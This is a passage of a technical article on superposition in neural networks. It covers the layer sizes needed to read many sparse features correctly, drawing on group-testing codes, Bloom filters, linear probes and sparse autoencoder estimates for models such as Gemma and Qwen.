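A feature can be safe against *k* others only if it has a neuron that no other feature uses or a code of at least *k* + 1 neurons. Otherwise, its code has at most *k* neurons, each shared with another feature, so *k* or fewer other features can cover it. In the network of Adler and colleagues, a feature with a code of four to six neurons is therefore safe against at most three to five others, unless it has a neuron to itself.

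The smallest codes that meet this requirement have exactly *k* + 1 neurons, and they show why the number of neurons a layer needs grows with the square of *k*. Suppose that every neuron belongs to at least two features and that another feature shares two neurons with one of these codes. That feature covers two neurons, and *k* − 1 more features can cover the other *k* − 1, so *k* features cover the whole code. To prevent false detections, no two codes can share a pair of neurons. Each code contains k(k + 1)/2 pairs, and the layer has only n(n − 1)/2. If there are more features than neurons, *n* must be larger than k² + k + 1.

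Codes of mixed sizes are harder to analyse. In 1985, Erdős, Frankl and Füredi conjectured that any *k*-disjunct code with more features than neurons needs at least (k + 1)² neurons. Huang and Liu's *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (October 2026) extended the method of counting pairs to reach a bound of k² + k + 2, close to the conjectured one. The best earlier bound for large *k* was about 0.86k².

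Hu and Zhang proved the full conjecture in the same month with a short argument from linear algebra. If there are more codes than neurons, two separate groups of codes can be given positive weights so that every neuron receives the same total weight from both groups. Together, the codes in the second group must then cover every code in the first. In a *k*-disjunct code, covering one code takes at least *k* + 1 others, and an inequality about weighted covers then gives the bound of (k + 1)² neurons.

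The bound is exact whenever *k* + 1 is a power of a prime. For *k* = 30, we can meet it by taking the code of 961 straight lines in the first row of the table above and adding 31 features that each use one whole column. This gives 992 features on 961 neurons, and no set of 30 active features can cause a false detection.

A layer of 1,000 neurons that represents more than 1,000 features therefore cannot guarantee correct readings when more than *k* = 30 features are active at once. But with random codes of the best size, the same layer can represent 100,000 features with 41 active at once and make only one false detection per input on average.

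Hu and Zhang's bound applies as soon as there is one more feature than there are neurons. For much larger numbers of features, the known lower bound is of the order of

k² × log(m) / log(k),

which D'yachkov and Rykov obtained in 1982. Gilboa and Gueron quote a version with an explicit constant: for large enough *n*, a *k*-disjunct code can have at most k^(8n/k²) features, so the layer needs at least k² log(m) / (8 log k) neurons. The best general constructions need on the order of k² log(m), which is more by a factor of log *k*. Hunter, Milojević and colleagues (2024), in *Disjoint pairs in set systems and combinatorics of low rank matrices*, describe closing this gap as an important open problem. The Kautz-Singleton code itself needs on the order of k² (log m / log k)² neurons, which matches the lower bound when *k* is a fixed power of *m*.

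These orders of magnitude leave out the constants, so the next table gives actual layer sizes for 100,000 features. The second column is the size of the smallest Kautz-Singleton layer that guarantees no false detections. The third is Hu and Zhang's lower bound for any code with that guarantee, and the fourth is the size at which random codes average one false detection per input.

| Active features, *k* | Kautz-Singleton guarantee | Lower bound for any guarantee | Random codes, one error per input |
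|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 961 | 121 | 240 |
| 20 | 1,927 | 441 | 480 |
| 40 | 6,561 | 1,681 | 960 |
| 80 | 25,677 | 6,561 | 1,920 |

For 10 or 20 active features, the lower bound doesn't rule out a better code that guarantees no false detections with about as many neurons as random codes need. For 40, any code with that guarantee needs at least 1.75 times as many neurons as random codes, and the Kautz-Singleton code needs nearly seven times as many.

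The number of neurons needed also depends on how many each feature may use. In *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing*, Inan, Kairouz and Ozgur (2017) study the case where each item can join only a limited number of tests, for example because each blood sample is small. If the limit is *k* tests per item, no design needs fewer tests than testing every item separately. With *k* + 1 tests per item, the total for *m* items falls to about (*k* + 1)√*m*, and with 2*k* + 1 it falls to about (2*k* + 1) times the cube root of *m*. For 100,000 features and *k* = 20, the corresponding Kautz-Singleton layers have 6,657 neurons if each feature uses 21 and 1,927 if each uses 41. A network that uses few neurons per feature would therefore need a much larger layer for the same guarantee.

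### Polynomial codes with random active features

Most of the extra neurons are needed to protect against every possible set of active features, including sets like the sixteen above. Mazumdar relaxes this requirement with almost disjunct codes, in which all but a fraction ε of the possible sets of *k* active features cover no absent feature. The 961-neuron code is strictly 15-disjunct, and for *k* = 16 it is almost disjunct, with ε at about 2 in 10^12.

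An almost disjunct code can need far fewer neurons than a disjunct one. With random codes, a number of neurons proportional to *k* log *m* is enough, but for a long time nobody had a fixed construction that needed so few. Mazumdar analyzed the average overlap between codes as well as the largest overlap, which reduced the number of neurons required from about *k*² to about *k*^1.5 when *k* is a fixed power of *m*.

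*On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing*, by Inan, Kairouz, Wootters and Ozgur, closed the remaining gap for a wide range of *k*. It uses the same construction with fewer columns. A guarantee for every active set may need all *q* columns, but for random active sets, a number of columns proportional to log *m* is enough.

1. Subtract the absent feature's polynomial from each active feature's polynomial. Since the layer uses every polynomial of degree at most *d*, the differences are *k* random nonzero polynomials.
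2. The absent feature is covered if every column is a root of at least one difference.
3. A random nonzero polynomial has at most one root on average. The *k* differences therefore have about *k* roots in total, and almost never more than 2*k*.
4. By symmetry, once the number of distinct roots is known, every set of that size is equally likely.
5. If *q* = 4*k*, at most half of the *q* numbers are roots. The probability that all *w* columns are roots is then at most 2^(−w).

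Slightly more than log2(m) columns are therefore enough to make a false detection unlikely anywhere among the *m* features. With *q* neurons in each column, the layer needs about 4k log2(m) neurons. The proof requires *k* to be at least on the order of log² *m*, because a few of the polynomials have many roots and the total is predictable only when averaged over enough of them.

In simulations with 500 items and 10 defectives, and with 2,000 items and 100 defectives, the polynomial design succeeded more often than two random designs with the same number of tests. These results suggested that the constant of 4 came from the proof and that the codes were better than it implied.

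Tran and Scarlett confirmed this in November 2026 in *Improved Constants in the Kautz-Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing*, which reduced the constant from 4 to 1/ln 2, or 1.44, the same as for random codes of nearly equal size. The older proof allowed for 2*k* roots when about *k* is enough, and correcting this alone lowers the constant to 1.88. The rest of the improvement comes from counting distinct roots. Several active features often have a root in the same column, so *k* polynomials have fewer than *k* different roots between them. If *q* is about *k*/ln 2, roughly half of the *q* numbers are roots, so roughly half of the layer is on, as in a Bloom filter with codes of the best size.

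Their theorem assumes that the active set is uniformly random, so every set of *k* features is equally likely. The number of features must be a whole power of *q*, with *q* proportional to *k*, and *k* must again be at least of the order of log² *m*. The result also describes the limit as *m* grows. For 100,000 features, log² *m* is about 276 in base 2, so the theorem may not cover a layer with 40 active features. Tran and Scarlett prove the same constant for a second decoder, which never makes a false detection but can miss active features.

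The family of codes that is best in the worst case may not be best on average. Gilboa and Gueron consider drawing *k* + 1 codes independently from the same distribution, and ask which distribution makes the first least likely to lie inside the union of the others. For *k* = 1, it is best to draw from the largest possible *k*-disjunct family. For every larger *k* and a large enough layer, drawing from all codes of one suitable size is better by a factor that grows exponentially with *n*. A *k*-disjunct family holds so few codes that the main risk is drawing the same one twice, which counts as a cover. The family of all codes of one size also allows covers by different codes, but these are rarer than the repeats in the *k*-disjunct family.

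The average error also has a lower limit. In the same setting, Hunter and colleagues prove that the probability of a cover is at least 2^(−n/k − 2) for any choice of codes. For random codes of the best size, the probability is about 2^(−0.69n/k), so no design can make the exponent more than about 1.44 times as large, apart from a small constant. Careful design can remove false detections below a chosen density, but its advantage over random codes is limited for typical inputs above that density.

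### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An average error rate describes random inputs, not inputs that someone has selected because they cause errors. In the layer of 1,000 neurons with random 20-neuron codes, for example, six random active features have less than a one in 10^18 chance of covering a given absent feature. But for a typical absent feature, about 580 of the other 100,000 features share exactly three neurons with it, and about 44 share exactly four. Someone who knows the codes can choose two features that share four neurons with it and four that share three, so that the six together cover all twenty. There should be hundreds of thousands of ways to do this.

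When the active features are random, the same layer rarely makes an error, even with 20 active. But someone who can choose the active features can cause an error with only six. With the polynomial code, no choice of 15 active features can cause an error.

An input can also be far from random without anyone intending it. A French recipe probably mentions butter more often than the average text does, so some features are active together much more often than chance would suggest. If the codes of these features together cover the code of an absent feature, the false detection will recur on every input that activates them all. Neither Bloom's formula nor the theorem of Tran and Scarlett predicts how often this happens, because both treat the active features as unrelated to the overlaps between codes. A disjunct code prevents false detections in this case too, as long as *k* is within its limit.

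A closely related problem arises in Bloom filters. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, point out that the usual error rate assumes queries are independent of the filter's random choices. That assumption fails when someone can see the answers and use them to choose the next query. Suppose a mail system stores approved senders in a Bloom filter and treats everyone else as spam. A spammer can send messages to their own account, note which sender addresses get through, and gradually learn to find many more that will. Similarly, a web proxy might use a filter to avoid searching its disk for pages it has not stored. An attacker who times the responses can find page addresses that trigger needless searches, then flood the proxy with them.

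Naor and Yogev model this as a game. The attacker chooses the stored set, queries the filter repeatedly, and then names a new element that should be a false positive. The filter passes if the attacker succeeds no more often than the filter's normal error rate. They prove that a filter using much less memory than an exact list can pass against every efficient attacker if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. The construction scrambles each element with a secret key before the filter looks up its positions, and the only extra memory it needs is for the key. The filter still produces false positives, but the attacker can no longer learn to predict them.

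Other filters, called *adaptive* filters, correct their false positives during use. *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) explains that they keep the false positive rate below a set level for any sequence of queries, but the program using the filter has to report each wrong "yes". The proxy can do this because a failed disk search reveals the error. Someone who reads a feature from a network often has no independent way to check whether the detection is false.

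The analogy with neural networks is only partial. Naor and Yogev's attacker gains mainly by choosing which element to query after the set has been stored. Someone trying to fool a feature readout would keep a fixed query, such as "does the text mention a dog?", and choose the input, which determines the active features. This control is indirect, because a text that activates exactly the six or sixteen features needed may be hard to write or may not exist. But an ordinary trained layer has no obvious equivalent of the secret key that protects the filter. Training fixes the codes, and anyone with the weights can try to estimate them. A disjunct code would not need secrecy, because its guarantee holds even against someone who knows every code.

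## What changes when activity is added up instead of being on or off?

The guarantees for neuron codes require each neuron to be clearly on or clearly off. In most trained layers, features that share a neuron add to or subtract from its activity, so a readout has to work with graded values. The usual readout is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, followed by a threshold. It starts making errors at much lower feature densities than the cover readout. With 20 features active in the layer of 1,000 neurons and 100,000 features, it makes about 20 false detections per input, while the cover readout makes almost none. It can also miss active features. The number of neurons it needs still grows roughly with *k*² if every possible input must be read correctly, and in proportion to *k* if reading most inputs correctly is enough.

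### Accepting an incomplete match

The smallest change to the cover readout is to report a feature when most of its neurons are on, rather than all of them. This helps if noise sometimes switches a neuron off, because the cover readout would then miss the feature, but it also makes false detections more likely. Ahmad and Hawkins calculated the increase for 1,024 neurons, 20 neurons per pattern and a union of 20 patterns. When all 20 neurons had to match, a random pattern that was not in the union passed about once in 5 billion cases. Requiring only 19 matches raised this to once in 123 million, and requiring only 18 raised it to once in 4 million.

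The figures for incomplete matches are a little too high. They fit a calculation with 1,004 neurons outside the union, but that is the number outside a single pattern, and a union of 20 patterns leaves only about 690 off. Ahmad and Hawkins's printed formula gives once in 8 billion for a full match and once in 8 million for 18 of 20. With either set of figures, tolerating two missing neurons multiplies the false matches by about a thousand. Most of that increase comes from the 190 ways to choose the two neurons. Another factor of four comes from each neuron being about twice as likely to be off as on at this density.

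Accepting 18 of 20 adds almost no false detections on sparse inputs but makes the readout useless on dense ones. In the layer of 1,000 neurons, it raises the expected number of false detections per input from 0.00003 to 0.02 at *k* = 20, from 0.75 to 105 at *k* = 40, and from 1,200 to 21,000 at *k* = 80.

Ahmad and Hawkins later applied this arithmetic to dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives its inputs, in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016). A short stretch of dendrite responds when enough of its connections are active together, so it works as a threshold readout. They derived formulas for false and missed matches, then simulated false matches with 100 million random trials per setting and missed matches with 10 million. The results were almost identical to the formulas' predictions. Over a wide range of assumptions, thresholds of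 9 to 20 active connections kept errors low without wasting connections, which is close to the range of 8 to 20 that experimenters have measured. The formulas assume that cells are either on or off and that their patterns are random and uncorrelated.

### Counting the features on each neuron

A neuron that adds up its inputs carries more information than one that is only on or off, because its activity shows how many active features use it. Some Bloom filters keep such counts so that a program can delete elements. *Autoscaling Bloom Filter* (Kleyko, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) uses the counts to reduce false positives. Its method sets two thresholds. The filter treats a position as on only if more than a chosen number of stored elements use it, and treats a queried element as stored if enough of that element's positions are on.

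Their example has 20 positions and four stored elements with three positions each. A fifth element was never stored, but all three of its positions are in use, so an ordinary Bloom filter reports it as stored. If a position counts as on only when at least two stored elements use it, the fifth element has only one position on, while every stored element has at least two. Requiring two positions to be on then gives the right answer for all five. But if a position counts as on only when all four stored elements use it, no threshold for the number of positions on will accept every stored element.

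Discarding lightly used positions can make the filter miss stored elements, so it is worthwhile only when the filter is badly overfull. In the layer of 1,000 neurons, the cover readout reports 45 per cent of absent features as present when 160 features are active. Suppose instead that a neuron counts as on only if at least four active features use it, and that a feature is reported if at least 11 of its 20 neurons are on. The formulas of Kleyko and colleagues then give a false-detection rate of 12 per cent, but 19 per cent of the active features are missed. At *k* = 80 there is little to gain. Requiring two users per neuron and 15 of 20 neurons misses a fifth of the active features and leaves the false-detection rate at 1.2 per cent, the same as for the cover readout.

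A simpler readout adds up the counts over a feature's code. With *k* = 40, each active feature shares 0.4 neurons on average with an absent one, so the absent feature's total averages 16. An active feature's total averages 35.6, including 20 from the feature itself. The totals vary across sets of active features, with a standard deviation of about 3.9.

Codes of different sizes can be compared by dividing the total by *w*, so that a feature contributes 1 to its own readout. The overlap between two random codes has a variance of about w²/n, so the sum of *k* such overlaps has a variance of about kw²/n. Dividing the total by *w* divides this variance by w², which leaves about k/n, the feature density. The code size drops out because the spread of the overlaps and the feature's own signal both grow in proportion to *w*.

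### Interference between random directions

The same k/n appears when each feature is a direction, with a positive or negative amount on every neuron. Suppose each direction is random and has length one, so the squares of its *n* amounts add up to one. The error rate then follows in four steps.

1. Each active feature adds its direction to the layer's activations.
2. The probe for a feature multiplies each activation by the feature's own amount on that neuron and adds the products. If the feature is active, it contributes 1. Every other active feature contributes its overlap with the probed direction.
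3. The overlap of two random directions averages zero, and its square averages 1/n. To see this, rotate the layer so that the first direction lies along one axis. The overlap is then a single coordinate of the second direction, and the squares of its *n* coordinates add up to one.
4. For an absent feature, the *k* overlaps are independent, so their sum has a variance of k/n. A sum of many small independent terms is close to a normal distribution.

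The natural threshold is 0.5, halfway between the average readout of an absent feature and that of an active one. Let Q(*z*) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The standard deviation here is √(k/n), so the probability of falsely detecting a given absent feature is

Q(0.5 × √(n/k)).

With 1,000 neurons and *k* = 40, the standard deviation is 0.2, so the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above zero. An absent feature exceeds it with probability 0.0062, which gives about 620 false detections over 100,000 features.

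| Active features, *k* | False detections, cover readout | False detections, linear readout | Missed detections, linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000000002 | 0.03 | 0.0000007 |
| 20 | 0.00003 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 620 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 1,200 | 3,900 | 3 |
| 160 | 45,000 | 10,500 | 17 |

The second column refers to on/off codes of 20 neurons and the other two to random directions. The cover readout makes far fewer false detections than the linear readout up to about 100 active features, where both make nearly 6,000 per input. Beyond that, it makes more. Its errors also grow much faster as more features become active. Going from 20 active features to 40 multiplies them by about 28,000, compared with 30 for the linear readout.

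The difference comes from how the two readouts treat a neuron that is off. At *k* = 40, about nine of the 20 neurons in an absent feature's code are off. For the cover readout, any one of them is enough to rule the feature out. In a sum, each one lowers the total only slightly, and higher counts from neurons shared by two or three active features can offset that. If the other eleven neurons have counts that add up to 26, the total is above 25.8, the midpoint between 16 and 35.6, and the summed readout wrongly reports the feature as present.

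The cover readout loses this advantage when few of the layer's neurons are off. It also needs neurons whose zeros are reliable evidence that a feature is absent. A layer has no such neurons if every feature adds a positive or negative amount to every neuron.

With 100,000 features and the threshold at half the signal, a layer needs about 73 neurons per active feature to limit the linear readout to one false detection per input. With the cover readout and the best random codes, it needs 24. A layer of 1,000 neurons can therefore handle about 13 active features with the linear readout and 41 with the cover readout.

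The normal curve is very accurate for random directions but less accurate for neuron codes with summed counts. Overlaps between codes cannot be negative, so the totals have a longer upper tail. In the example with 40 active features, a threshold halfway between 16 and 35.6 gives about 1,200 false detections per input, twice the estimate from the normal curve.

Choosing the directions more carefully hardly reduces the average interference. Shi and colleagues review a result showing that, for *m* features on *n* neurons, the squares of all the overlaps between directions of length one must add up to at least m(m − n)/n. With 100,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the average squared overlap is at least 0.00099, compared with 0.001 for random directions.

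A different set of probe directions can reduce the readout's squared error without improving detection. Shi and colleagues show that when the directions meet this bound exactly, the best linear readout has *n*/*m* times the squared error of the ordinary one. The improvement comes from multiplying every readout by *n*/*m*, or one hundredth in the example. That brings the readouts of the many absent features closer to their true value of zero, but shrinks the active features' signal by the same factor, so telling the two apart is no easier.

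### Missed detections

An active feature can be missed because interference can be negative. Its readout is 1 plus its overlaps with the other *k* − 1 active features, so it falls below the threshold when those overlaps sum to less than −0.5. The probability of missing a given active feature is almost the same as that of falsely detecting a given absent one, and false detections are far more numerous only because there are so many more absent features. At *k* = 40, the linear readout misses 0.6 per cent of active features, or about one every four or five inputs, while about 94 per cent of its detections are false.

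A Bloom filter's only errors are false detections, but a linear readout can therefore also miss active features, and the threshold determines which error is more common. Allowing only one false detection per input at *k* = 40 requires raising the threshold to 0.85, and the readout then misses about nine of the 40 active features. At *k* = 80, the threshold has to rise to 1.21, which is more than the feature's own signal, and the readout misses about 61 of the 80.

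A layer's active features usually have different strengths, which changes what *k* means. If feature *j* is active with strength *x*(*j*), it adds *x*(*j*)²/*n* to the variance of the interference, so one feature of strength 3 interferes as much as nine features of strength 1. A weak feature may also fall below the threshold even without interference.

Noise in the activations acts like additional active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that the variances of independent noise and interference add, so more of one means that less of the other can be tolerated. In the example, interference has a variance of 0.02 at *k* = 20. If noise adds another 0.02 to the variance of each readout, the number of false detections rises from 20 to 620, as if 40 features were active.

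Many language models use RMSNorm to rescale a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. This does not remove interference because, as Vompa notes, it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor. It does change the effect of a fixed threshold. The combined length of *k* random directions is about √k, so after rescaling, each feature's signal shrinks as more features become active, while the interference stays the same size.

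Suppose someone sets the threshold at half the rescaled signal for inputs with 20 active features. On inputs with 80 active features, the rescaled signal is half as strong, so it equals the threshold. The readout then misses about half of the active features, while false detections stay at about 20 per input. If the layer doesn't rescale its activations, the same increase in density can instead appear as extra detections.

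### What it takes to read every input correctly

So far the active features have been chosen at random. Out of 100,000 random directions in a layer of 1,000 neurons, the few that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps of about 0.13 each. For most absent features, the four features with the largest overlaps are enough to exceed the threshold of 0.5 when they are active together. Four random active features would exceed it with a probability of only about one in 10^15.

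The largest overlap among all five billion pairs of features is about 0.2. Two overlaps of that size total less than 0.5 and three total more, so counting overlaps this way guarantees correct readings only when at most two features are active. Random codes of 20 neurons gave the same limit under the on/off rule.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons are enough to guarantee that feature values can be recovered for every input. They separated two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can recover each value. They required each probe to return the correct value to within an error ε for every input with at most *k*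 active features and values between −1 and 1.

For a fixed ε, they proved that a number of neurons proportional to k² log(m) is enough, and that at least on the order of

k² × log(m/k) / log(k)

neurons are necessary. The number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as long as few are active together.

If no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k, then *k* active features interfere by at most ε in total. Random directions in *n* dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√n, and the largest overlap among *m* directions is greater by a factor that grows with √(log m). Keeping the largest overlap below ε/k therefore takes a number of neurons proportional to k² log(m)/ε², which gives the upper bound.

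The lower bound is harder to prove because the directions can be chosen cleverly and the probes need not match them. Garg and colleagues prove it by contradiction in five steps.

1. Write a table with one row per probe and one column per feature. Each entry shows how strongly that probe responds to that feature. Entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, and the others are interference.
2. Every response has to pass through the *n* neurons, so the table's rank, the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows, is at most *n*. A theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon says that a large table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *n* is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k.
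3. The same is true of any group of about m/(4k) features, because the part of the table that belongs to the group also has rank at most *n*. Every such group contains an interfering pair.
4. Now draw a network in which a line joins each interfering pair. Turán's theorem says that if every group of a certain size contains a line, there must be many lines overall. There are enough for some probe to respond too strongly to at least 2*k* other features.
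5. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign. If those *k* features are active together, their interference adds up to more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

A perfect table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank *m*, so it would need one neuron per feature. Superposition is possible because a table with small errors can have a much lower rank, and Alon's theorem limits how much lower. Alon applies the same kind of bound to problems in geometry, coding theory and the theory of finite sets in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*.

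Adding a bias and an activation function such as the ReLU to the probe does not change this growth. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either active or inactive, where each probe only has to put the two cases on opposite sides of a threshold. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two readouts, so if its outputs separate active from inactive features, some threshold on the original sums does too. The result therefore applies to a neuron in the next layer that is used to detect a feature in a single step.

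A ReLU can still help recover a feature's value. Shi and colleagues return to their example of two features that share one number, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. When both features are rare, the best linear readout of the first gives about 0.5 if only the first is active and about −0.5 if only the second is, which leaves half of the first feature's variance unexplained. Applying a ReLU to the shared number gives the correct values, 1 and 0. The ReLU doesn't improve detection, because a threshold between 0 and 0.5 on the linear readout already picks out the first feature. Both readouts miss the features when they are active together.

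The lower bound also depends on the probes, so the angles between feature directions can be misleading. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel but every feature is readable. They do this by adding the same large component to directions that start out nearly perpendicular. The probes don't respond to that component, so it causes little interference. On/off neuron codes also share a component, though a smaller one, because they contain only positive amounts and so partly point the same way. Subtracting the average total from the readout removes the shared part. Therefore, if two features have very similar directions, that is only weak evidence that one will set off the other's probe, unless the directions and probes all have lengths close to one.

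### What it takes to read most inputs correctly

Vompa's September 2026 result covers the other case, where the set of active features is given and the directions are random. If the activations contain no noise, every readout is within ε of its true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that the layer has at least

n = (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

neurons. The number of neurons now grows in proportion to *k*. The proof uses the same variance of k/n. It bounds the probability that interference in one readout exceeds ε, then adds up these probabilities over all *m* features. The sum has one part for absent features, where the error could cause a false detection, and one for active features, where it could cause a missed one.

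In a trained network the directions are fixed and the inputs vary, which is the reverse of Vompa's setting. We can still use the result to learn about inputs. If every set of *k* features fails with a probability of at most 1 per cent when the directions are drawn at random, then at most 1 per cent of the sets fail on average across layers drawn this way, though the result doesn't identify which ones.

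Vompa tested the normal estimate in simulations without noise, in which *k* randomly chosen features were active with strength 1. The layers had 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons and between 512 and 4,096 features, with 2 to 24 active at once. For each combination, Vompa ran 40,000 trials and checked how often at least one readout was wrong by more than a set tolerance, from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison used only settings with at least 100 failures, a rate of 0.25 per cent, to keep the statistical error in the observed rate below about 10 per cent.

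The estimated failure rate approached the observed rate as failures became rarer. The estimate adds up the failure probabilities of separate features, so it counts an input more than once if several readouts fail together, which matters less when failures are rare. The results were similar for three random ways of generating the directions. The simulations therefore confirm the formula for random directions, but they do not test whether a trained language model has such directions. Vompa describes the link to language models as speculative.

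For 100,000 features, the two results give very different layer sizes. The second column of the next table shows Vompa's bound for an error of at most 0.5 in every readout, with 99 per cent probability. The third column shows the layer size at which Garg and colleagues' proof guarantees the same accuracy for every input.

| Active features, *k* | Given set, 99 per cent | Every set, random directions | Every set, polynomial codes |
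|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,345 | 18,400 | 961 |
| 20 | 2,690 | 73,700 | 1,927 |
| 40 | 5,380 | 295,000 | 6,561 |
| 80 | 10,760 | 1,180,000 | 25,677 |

With about 24 or more active features, the third column exceeds 100,000, so giving each of the 100,000 features its own neuron would use fewer neurons. The proof shows how the number of neurons grows, but its constants are too large for choosing the size of a real layer. The conditions for the lower bound for reading values hold only up to 17 active features when there are 100,000 features and the allowed error is 0.5.

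The last column shows that the Kautz-Singleton codes also work when activity is added up, provided that each feature is either fully active or inactive. Each code has *w* neurons, and *w* is greater than *ks*, where *s* is the largest overlap between two codes. An active feature's total is at least *w*, and an absent feature's total is at most *ks*, so a threshold between *ks* and *w* produces no false positives or false negatives.

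These codes need far fewer neurons than the third column lists, but they tolerate little noise. At *k* = 40, an active feature's total is at least 81, while an absent feature's total can be as high as 80. If active features could differ in strength, a weak one would fall below the threshold. Random directions with the number of neurons in the third column keep every readout within 0.5 of the true value, whatever the strengths.

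The pair of results for linear readouts matches the one for group testing closely.

| Requirement | On/off activity | Added activity, linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Every input: enough neurons | k² log(m) | k² log(m) |
| Every input: necessary neurons | k² log(m) / log(k) | k² log(m/k) / log(k) |
| Random active features: enough neurons | k log(m) | k log(m) |

For both the cover and linear readouts, the lower bound on the neurons needed to guarantee correct results for every input is below the upper bound by about a factor of log *k*. Both readouts also need far fewer neurons if rare errors are acceptable, but the constants differ. At *k* = 40, the cover readout with the best random codes needs about 1,340 neurons to average one false detection per hundred inputs. The linear readout with random directions needs about 4,300 according to the normal estimate, or 5,380 according to Vompa's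 more cautious bound.

The need for quadratically many neurons also has a different cause in each case. With on/off neurons, it comes from the layer, because a covered feature doesn't change the activations. When activity is added up, the layer can still contain the missing information, and the quadratic requirement comes from reading each feature separately with a single weighted sum. Garg and colleagues cite a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With suitable directions, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to exactly recover every input with at most *k* active features, if the decoder can search for the sparsest explanation of all the activations together. Vompa's improved autoencoder tries to exploit this difference.

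## How many features are active at once in real models, and how unevenly?

The error formulas depend on how many neurons a layer has, how many features it represents and how many of those features are active at once. The neuron count is public for open models, but researchers have to estimate the other two, usually with sparse autoencoders. Several estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the number of active features at 100 to 300 in layers of 2,300 to 3,600 neurons. If the feature directions were random, a linear readout of such layers would make from about a hundred to several thousand false detections at a time.

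These estimates are rough because the number of active features depends partly on the researcher's settings. The average number is also a poor guide to the error rate, since inputs with unusually many active features can cause nearly all the errors.

### What a sparse autoencoder counts

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations for each token (a word or part of a word) as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers often call these directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself uses.

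1. It takes a weighted sum of the activations for every latent and sets the result to zero if it falls below a threshold.
2. It multiplies each latent's direction by the value that remains and adds up the results to approximate the original activations.

Training rewards a close approximation that uses few nonzero values. If the latents match the model's features, the size of the dictionary (the full set of latents) estimates *m*, and the average number of nonzero latents estimates *k*. The first step amounts to a large set of linear probes with thresholds, so the formula for random directions, Q(0.5 × √(n/k)), roughly predicts its errors.

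| Model | Neurons, *n* | Latents, *m* | Active at once, *k* | Neurons per active latent | Estimated false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | about 100 | 23 | 130 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger dictionary | 2,304 | 32,768 | about 200 | 12 | 1,500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 114,688 | 219 to 301 | 12 to 16 | 2,500 to 4,800 |

The first row describes the autoencoders used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one for each of the model's 26 layers. The second uses the setting that worked best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). The third comes from *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), which trained autoencoders on spatial reasoning tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic. The average was lowest for an Arabic task and highest for an English one.

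All three layers have far more than one active feature per 73 neurons, the density at which a linear readout of 100,000 random directions averages one false detection per input.

### How the settings affect *k*

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. They set targets of 10 to 150 active latents and penalised departures from the target. For most users, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of 262,000 latents with 30 to 60 active. The count can be far higher with other settings. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* lists an average of 1,151 active latents in a layer of 1,536 neurons.

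Because of these targets, the published averages are little guide to how density changes with depth. The Gemma 2 2B autoencoders have about 100 active latents in every layer because the researchers picked the ones closest to 100. Autoencoders that cover several layers are more informative because they can divide a shared total of active latents between layers. McDougall and colleagues found that each layer's share rises through the network and drops near the end.

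A fixed *k* can also leave much more of the variance in activations unexplained in some layers than in others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders left 6 per cent unexplained at layer 0 and 53 per cent at layer 22.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that *k* has a correct value and that other values produce wrong latents. They tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With only five, every latent mixed several features that tended to occur together. The mixed latents approximated the data better than the true features did, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88, so training favoured the mixed latents. Too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

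Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on two indirect signs: how much the latents' directions overlapped, and how well small groups of latents worked as probes on more than 100 tasks. Both suggested about 200 active latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, whereas many published autoencoders have fewer than 100. The overlap measure is better for ruling out low values than for finding the best one, because it hardly changes over a wide range. Having 750 active latents seemed to be too many for some latents and too few for others.

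An autoencoder with too few active latents therefore underestimates *k* and can add false detections of its own. If one latent mixes two features, it may activate for either, even when the layer represents them separately. High scores on standard evaluations do not rule this out. Shi and colleagues review evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

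The total number of features, *m*, is also uncertain. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate an "effective" number that gives less weight to rare and weak latents. They calculate each latent's share *p* of the total activity over many inputs, find the entropy H = −Σ p ln(p), and take e^H as the effective number. Four latents count as four if their shares are equal, but as about 2.6 if one has 70 per cent of the activity and the others have 10 per cent each.

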